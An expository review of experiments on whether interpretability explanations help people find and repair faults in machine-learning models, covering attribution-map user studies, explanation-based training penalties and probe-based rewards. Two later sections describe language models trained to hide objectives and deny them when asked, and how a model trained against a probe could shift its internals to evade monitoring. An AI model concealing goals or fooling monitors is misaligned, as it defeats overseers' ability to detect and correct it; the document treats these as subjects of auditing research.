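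Engineers adopted gates as a useful repair before anyone agreed on the explanation, and gates may not be the best repair. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that they increase memory use during training and that its own methods reach a similar loss. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence for gates comes from a fairly small model and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which don't match the architectures or text lengths now in use.

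### What published cases cannot show

These cases prove that explanations sometimes reveal important faults. They don't show how often, because unhelpful explanations mostly go unpublished. Suppose a hundred teams each face the ten possible causes in the worked example and use a method that is no better than guessing. The method's first suggestion will be right for about ten of them. All ten can publish a true account of an explanation that led directly to a repair, even though the hundred teams lost an average of half a day each by using the method. A reader who sees only those ten accounts can't distinguish this method from one that is right 60% of the time.

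The people reporting these cases also tend to have a stake in the outcome. Zeiler and Fergus were introducing a visualisation method, Lapuschkin and colleagues were introducing a program for sorting attribution maps, and Rudin argues for interpretable models. Their findings may still be right, but they were more likely to look for successes than for an easier method that would have done as well.

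None of the cases includes a comparison team that worked on the same fault without the explanation. Such a team might have sorted the mistakes by type, checked a sample of the data by hand or tried repairs at random. It would probably have struggled with the horse classifier, whose fault was hidden among its correct answers. It might have done well in the manhole case, where people who knew the records could have checked them directly. For attention sinks, a search through more than 30 designs found a good repair with little help from the diagnosis.

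Researchers can also find a fault without repairing it. Gao and colleagues' circuit for counting brackets correctly predicted errors in ordinary language models, but predicting the errors did not remove them. The horse and pneumonia cases are likewise better evidence that a fault was found than that the model improved. Of the five cases, only the redesigned image network and the gated language models have scores on the same test before and after the change, and in both, something other than the explanation accounts for part of the gain.

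## Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults

The case reports had no comparison team working without the explanation, but experimenters can include one. They train one model with a deliberate fault and another without it, give some participants explanations and others only the models' predictions, and record which models each participant rejects.

Testing people on a sound model is as important as including a group without explanations. Suppose 30% of people without explanations reject the faulty model and 10% reject the sound one, and explanations raise those figures to 60% and 40%. Twice as many people now catch the fault, but the gap between the two rejection rates is still 20 percentage points, because the explanations have made people more suspicious of both models.

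Few experiments include every part of this design. In several, participants rate a model instead of naming its fault, so the results are average ratings, not detection rates. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from current tests might not transfer to real use.

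### Judging a dog classifier by its attribution maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and attribution maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

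The researchers prepared a working classifier for ten dog breeds and four faulty cases. One model had random weights in its final layer, and another was trained on randomly labelled photographs. In the third case, the working model had to label breeds it had never seen. The last model could identify a breed by its background, because all the training photographs of each breed had the same one, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

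Participants rejected the first three mainly because the labels were wrong, and they could have done so without any maps. The shortcut was a better test of the maps, because the photographs they saw had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the labels were little help in spotting it. The table shows the average ratings for three kinds of map. A gradient map scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

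| Type of map | Sound model | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty model almost two points lower than the sound one with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. For every type of map, most participants said the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model.

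Every tester in this experiment had maps, so it can't show how much of their doubt came from the maps. A tester who noticed that every beagle was standing in a canyon might have become suspicious from the photographs alone.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps without human readers, using a small network that distinguished birds against a blue sky from dogs in a bamboo forest. All 15 methods highlighted the background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a reference map, where 1 means identical, so the maps did contain evidence that the network relied on the background. But the map for a wrongly labelled training photograph looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label (0.73 to 0.99), so even a careful reader would have had little evidence that the label was wrong.

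### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The later experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the dog classifier might rely on a shortcut.

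Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user defines with example images. A third group saw the training photographs that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median rating on the same five-point scale.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
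|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3. The effect was statistically significant for all three methods, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues don't count it as a rejection. The influential photographs also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection of a fault. A median of 3 could mean that everyone was undecided or that participants were sharply divided.

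Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Those who were warned but saw only predictions still gave it a 4.

TCAV depends on the user already suspecting the fault, because the user has to choose which concepts to test. The researchers showed this with a network that estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. They had pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one age group. A TCAV test for the tag revealed the problem, but tests for the wrist and finger joints did not. Attribution maps have a similar limit, since a map can highlight the tag only if the engineer happens to look at an X-ray that has one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag partly because it was in a fifth of the horse photographs.

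Even a known shortcut can be hard to see in the maps. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 when it was a tag. The maps also gave false alarms when the researchers added the tag to X-rays and gave them to a sound model. Although this model did not rely on the tag, its maps partly matched the pattern expected from a faulty one (0.46 to 0.61). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs to check whether erasing it changes the prediction, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

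*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts, and proposes a way to score any explanation method on this ability. A high score would mean that the explanations contain a usable clue, but not that an engineer would notice it. The dog-classifier experiments suggest that people often don't act on the clues they have.

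### Data scientists who explained the faults away

Participants in the dog experiments had varied backgrounds, and professionals might do better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a large technology company as they examined a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM and its plotted curves, and five used the post-hoc method SHAP to explain a boosted-tree model of similar accuracy. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked the participants a question about each one.

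| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age, 38, in place of the real one | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Participants noticed these faults in 11 of 44 opportunities, or 25%, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did better on two other issues that did not require them to spot anything odd in a plot. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

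The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plots. One participant who saw it wasn't sure why it was there, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. No participants searched for the faults without a tool, so the 25% doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered the search.

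Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real plots, but they were about as confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion.

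Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and only 1.9% could do so for the other plots. GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models, but they tested decision trees and linear regressions, mostly on people outside machine learning.

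### Seeing the formula behind a price

A faithful explanation can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula.

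The simplest version of the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, on top of a fixed amount. It doesn't include the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment is $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one bathroom. Anyone who noticed the odd layout could have lowered the estimate.

People who saw the formula with only two features were better at predicting what the model would predict. But in the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who received a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers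 in the formula drew attention away from the apartment itself.

People with a model were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people without one, though they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions. But for an unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had never seen the model gave the most accurate estimates.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the system working alone. Explanations from the system made no significant difference. Even when people make better decisions with a model, the model itself doesn't improve. A buyer who ignores an inflated price has made a better decision, but the formula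 will still add $350,000 per bathroom for the next buyer.

### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

Researchers have begun planting faults in language models too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then looked for this hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

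The fourth team is the closest this game has to a baseline of only questioning the model. It lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal numbers, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour with unusual prompts. Only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain part of the result.

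In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests easier to repeat by building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models are designed not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts, which doesn't require an explanation of the investigated model's internal workings. Because the investigator was an AI agent, this result doesn't show which tools would help a person most.

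The way the researchers planted a behaviour also affected how hard it was to find. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder. A tool's success rate on planted faults therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted them, and faults that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

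### When explanations helped and when they misled

Explanations gave false confidence mainly when they looked plausible and the reader had no particular fault in mind. Readers who can invent a reason for any pattern an explanation shows will find few faults this way. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, for example, one participant saw that the model treated widowed people as more likely to have high incomes. The participant approved of this, reasoning that widowed people were more likely to inherit.

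Explanations were more useful to people who already suspected a problem, such as the participants who had both a warning and TCAV. To reveal faults, an explanation method also has to be faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers and found that some popular attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before. Such maps can't reveal a fault in those layers, even to a skilled reader.

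Expertise seems to help, although the evidence is weaker. In the survey, people with more years of machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the correlations between experience and confidence were small (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide a better example in how they designed the apartment experiments. They chose the unusual apartments by reading the formula, seeing how much it adds for a bathroom, and working out which layouts it would overprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same formula made participants less likely to correct the price, but the participants were trying to value an apartment rather than looking for a way to make the model fail, as the researchers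 were.

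## Experiments that train models on explanations

Researchers can also include explanations in training directly, so that nobody has to read one, suspect a problem and devise a fix. The training program then scores a model on its reasons as well as its answers.

### Penalising wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a method in which a person marks the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. For each marked pixel, the program calculates the input gradient, which is the pixel's score in a gradient map. Training then minimises

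loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared input gradients over the marked pixels)

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much the reasons count.

To test the method, Ross and colleagues planted a shortcut in a set of handwritten digits by adding a small grey swatch to a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a swatch of shade 180 and every 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images the shades were random. A network that relied on the swatches would classify a 7 with a swatch of shade 180 as a 3.

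In an invented example, a network gives the right digit a probability of 90%, partly because of the swatch. Its prediction error is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If each of the swatch's 16 pixels has a gradient of 0.003 and λ is 1,000, the penalty is 1,000 × 16 × 0.003², or 0.14, and the total loss is 0.25. A network that does not use the swatch and gives the right digit a probability of only 80% has a prediction error of 0.22 and no penalty, so its total loss is 0.22. Training therefore favours the second network, even though it gives the right digit a lower probability.

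On ordinary digits without swatches, the researchers' network got 96% of the test images right. When they trained it on digits with swatches, it got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Adding the penalty brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits. In another experiment, they attached measurements of iris flowers to breast cancer records so that the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis. The network was right 92% of the time with the flower measurements and 81% without them. With the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same either way.

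Choosing λ, the weight on the penalty, is difficult because held-out examples from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

Marking irrelevant parts of the input can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. In one toy task, a network had to learn whether the four corners of a tiny image were the same colour. It needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without the marks, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant. However, these marks nearly revealed the rule, because they left only the pixels that determined the answer.

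### Skin photographs with coloured patches

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studies a shortcut that arose by accident, unlike the ones Ross and colleagues planted. In a public collection of photographs of skin lesions, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancers do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer.

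Rieger and colleagues used a different penalty. Their method splits the network's score into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels, here the patch, and the part that comes from everything else, and it penalises the first part. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark thousands of photographs by hand. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three training runs.

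| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only images without patches | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| All images, Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| All images, Rieger and colleagues' penalty | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The new penalty raised the score on images without patches by 0.05. Leaving the patched photographs out of training raised it by 0.03, and that requires no explanation method, only knowing which photographs have patches. The penalty therefore added about 0.02 beyond what this simpler method achieved. The score also rose on the full test set, where patches still helped identify many benign lesions, so ignoring the patches did not reduce performance on familiar data.

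The older penalty made the network worse, but the comparison may be unfair to it. Rieger and colleagues say it used so much memory that they had to train in small batches and could not search widely for good settings. When they repeated the test with digits and swatches, the older penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, slightly above the 97.2% reached with their own penalty.

The two penalties differed most when the shortcut was not confined to one part of the image. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours for testing. An ordinary network and one trained with the older penalty each classified only 0.2% of the test digits correctly. The new penalty, which discouraged the network from relying on single pixels, raised accuracy to 31.0%. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing but still poor, and the researchers note that converting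 the images to grey would easily solve the problem.

### Better predictions without better maps

If these penalties work by correcting what a network bases its predictions on, the networks whose attribution maps improve most should also do best on changed data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* but found evidence against it.

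They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, some taken from the front and some from the back. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set they came mostly from the other. Boxes marked the areas of the lungs that showed the disease. The researchers tried five ways of using the boxes:

- Scrambling changes the training images by shuffling all the pixels outside the box.
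- ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's internal numbers for the original image and for the scrambled one.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the original from the scrambled image using those numbers, and trains the first network to make this impossible.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the box.
- The last method is Ross and colleagues' penalty, which does the same with a slightly different formula.

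Map overlap in the table is the area that the box and the highlighted region share, divided by the total area they cover. The last column comes from a version of the data in which the view was unrelated to pneumonia.

| Training | AUC, view misleading | Map overlap, view misleading | AUC, view unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Scrambling | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
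| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network scored far below 0.5, the score for random guessing, because it had learned to recognise the view, which was associated with the opposite label in these images. ActDiff predicted best on these images, but its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance.

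A second test, on enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, gave more mixed results. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the predictions, but the largest gain in AUC, from 0.70 to 0.77, came from scrambling, which did not clearly improve the maps. Across all the training runs, networks with better maps tended to predict better on synthetic images, where the shortcut was a small shape in a corner, but not on either set of real X-rays.

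One likely reason is that a shortcut can be in the same part of the image as the relevant features. A change of view alters how the lungs look, so a network can recognise the view from inside the box, and its map will look right even though the network is using the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a network can learn a pattern inside the box and respond to the same pattern elsewhere in a new image.

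The boxes contained useful information, since three of the five methods beat both ordinary training and chance when the view was misleading. But none of the five beat ordinary training when the view was unrelated to the disease, and ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. A hospital would gain from such a method only if it expected a pattern in its old X-rays not to hold in future ones. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small data sets with extreme differences between training and test images, and that other settings might show a stronger link between maps and predictions.

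### When written explanations tell a model something new

Unlike a box that shows where to look, a sentence can also give a reason. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested whether such reasons help a language model classify text. They began with an artificial task in which they controlled exactly what the explanations contained.

Each example was a list of 20 numbers. The first two numbers determined which other numbers the model had to count. For instance, a list beginning 962, 1 belonged to class 1 if it contained more 80s than 40s, while for a list beginning 962, 2 the model had to compare the number of 17s and 27s. The explanation for both lists was the set 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. The model never saw the explanation for the list it was classifying, but it could look up explanations for earlier lists.

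With 5,000 training lists, the model was right about 62% of the time without explanations and more than 98% of the time with them. Increasing the training set to 50,000 lists without adding explanations raised accuracy to only 87%.

Hase and Bansal then tried three real data sets. In one, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other two it had to identify the relationship between two things named in a sentence. Explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. On one of these data sets, doubling the training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

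The researchers suggest six conditions for this kind of training to work. Most basically, the explanation must let the model infer something it could not infer from the input alone. One of the real explanations, "Not all babies are blonde", probably adds nothing that a language model hasn't already learned. The explanation must also apply to other examples, and the model needs an easy way to find it. When the researchers removed the opening number that linked each list to its explanation, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The model must also be able to learn what the explanation means. Finally, the part that searches for explanations and the part that uses them must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

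People can easily overestimate how well a model can use an explanation. In one version of the task, Hase and Bansal gave the model only the two numbers it had to count, which looks like a clearer hint, but accuracy stayed at around 75%. Explanations also failed when the right pair and the wrong pair always agreed in the training data. With such a perfect shortcut, the labels don't distinguish the right feature from the wrong one. A penalty can still help, because it lowers the score of any model that uses the wrong feature.

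These experiments used RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to need explanations less, because they contain more knowledge, but also to interpret them better.

### Training a network on its own explanations

Human explanations are expensive to collect, so some researchers use explanations computed from the model itself. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier, made attribution maps for its images and erased every pixel that did not support the correct class. They then trained the classifier further on the masked images.

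Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 98.2% on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. It rose from 85.7% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.3% to 97.8% on pictures of clothing.

However, the researchers needed the correct label of each test image to make its map. The pixels that favour "ship" differ from the pixels that favour "truck", so the shape of the mask can reveal the label. The researchers call the assumption that someone knows the right class "unrealistic" and say they wanted to find out whether an ideal explanation could help. The result therefore doesn't show what accuracy a user would get on a new photograph. Hase and Bansal warn that human explanations have the same problem, because a person who explains an answer usually reveals it.

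A later method avoids giving away the test labels. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, first train an ordinary classifier and use SHAP to make a map for the correct class of each training image. They then add a second network, which learns to predict these maps from the images. The last layer of the classifier receives the internal numbers of both networks and is trained on

loss = classification error + λ × (squared difference between predicted and actual maps)

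For a new image, the second network predicts a map without knowing the label. The researchers report that this improved three standard networks on all three image collections they tried.

The baseline is the same system without the second network. The second network uses the same architecture as the classifier, so the full system has far more weights than the baseline. The second network also passes its 512 internal numbers directly to the final classifier, so it would help classify images even if λ were zero and the maps played no part in training. Beating the baseline therefore does not show that the maps caused the improvement.

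### Where a gain can come from

When a person marks a swatch as irrelevant, they tell the training program that the swatch will stop predicting the digit, which the training images do not show. That information explains the gain on changed data. A map that a program computes from the network, the training images and their labels adds no such information, because training already had access to all three.

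According to learning theory, such a map can still help. It may steer training away from models that fit the sample by luck, which lowers estimation error, or it may help the algorithm find a good model it would otherwise miss, which lowers optimization error. This may partly explain why small models in the comparison on 90 tabular data sets did slightly better when they learned from an opaque model's predictions, even though those predictions added no new data.

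But other methods can lower the same errors without any explanation. Ross and colleagues cite work from 1992 that found that penalising all of a network's input gradients, relevant or not, can improve its accuracy on new examples. Larger networks and longer training can also help. To credit a gain to the explanations, researchers would need to compare the model with one of the same size, trained for the same time and with an equally well-tuned ordinary penalty. A useful test for a method like IMPACTX would be to keep the second network but shuffle the maps among the images. If accuracy stayed the same, the content of the maps would not matter.

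A network's own maps also provide no signal that a shortcut is wrong. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag produced maps that highlighted the tag, so training a second network to predict those maps would have reinforced the mistake.

Ross and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require people to mark irrelevant features in advance. They trained one network, marked the features it relied on as irrelevant, and then trained a second network, which had to find a different rule. On the digits with swatches, the second network reached ordinary accuracy although nobody had told it about the swatches. Someone still has to choose between the two networks, and there is no basis in the original data for preferring the second. The researchers suggest that an expert examine both, so the method still depends on human knowledge at the end.

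### Using a language model's internal features as a reward

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has applied a similar idea to language models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. Checking every claim with a strong model and a web search throughout training costs too much, so they used probes that read the model's internal numbers instead.

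1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual answers, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, picks out each claim that someone could check and uses web searches to label it as supported or not.
2. The researchers use these labels to train two probes on Gemma's internal numbers. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is false.
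3. When that probability is high, a separate prompt asks Gemma whether it wants to keep, retract or correct the claim, and Gemma writes a response.
4. Gemini grades a sample of these responses. The researchers train two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Gemma then goes through reinforcement learning. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings from the original Gemma for being legible and on topic.

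Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

The whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The researchers divide this reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
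| Corrections inserted into an answer lead to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 |

Running the trained model by itself would give only the 10 points. The other 48 require running the probes while the model writes and inserting the model's corrections into the text. For the headline figure, Gemma also wrote 32 responses to each doubtful claim. The system took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct and kept the response that the probes scored highest. Dropping this selection made the total only slightly worse, but leaving the corrections out of the text reduced it to 31%.

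Training contributed to the 48 points, because the trained model resolved a larger share of the doubtful claims. But the original Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to that 31% when the same probes monitored it and its corrections were inserted. Roughly half of the headline figure could therefore be achieved without using features as rewards.

Reducing hallucinations also doesn't always give the reader the right fact. At test time the probes detected 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard tests were mostly within a point of the original's. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2.

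Gemini's labels add new information to this system, and the probes extend it to many more examples with little compute. It is less clear whether reading internal numbers is better than training on the labels in some other way. When the probes and Gemma's own written ratings were each used to choose among 256 of its responses, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This suggests that Gemma's internal numbers contain information that its written ratings don't. But only the probes had learned from Gemini's labels, so a closer comparison would be with a model that is trained on the same labels but reads only the text.

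Gemini also graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools it had used to label the training data. If it tends to misjudge certain kinds of claim, the system may have learned to get high grades from Gemini rather than to be accurate. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Goodfire's "features" are the properties its probes can detect, and each probe needs labelled examples of its property. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, and developers hoped these features would be useful for practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

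In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues and, separately, a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did not beat simple baselines, including ordinary probes, on practical tasks. These findings suggest that success with probes is no evidence that more elaborate interpretability tools will also improve performance. They do not count against Goodfire's method, which relies on probes.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. An engineer can't train a probe for a fault that no one has thought of, but can browse an autoencoder's features for something odd.

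### Whether training spoils the probe

Engineers also use probes to monitor models after release, and many researchers worry that training a model against a probe will make the probe useless for monitoring. A model could raise its score by becoming more truthful, or by changing its internal numbers so that the probe scores false claims as true. In the second case, the score would improve while the hallucinations continued, and the engineers could no longer use the probe to detect them. Kirchner and colleagues raised a similar concern about training pressure on written reasoning.

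Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the trained model's text and the probes score the copy's activations, so the trained model can influence the score only through its words. Because it might still learn wording that misleads the probes, the researchers also rewarded legible, relevant responses.

After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used the scores to choose among its responses. The chosen responses were about as good as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The probes that detect false claims also worked on the trained model. Of the claims they flagged, 85% to 88% were false, depending on whether the system inserted corrections.

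Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, though this might change with more training. The evidence comes from 360 training steps on one model and one kind of error, and Gemini's independent check on the claims could have revealed a failure at any point. A developer who used probes as rewards because no outside check existed would not have that safeguard.
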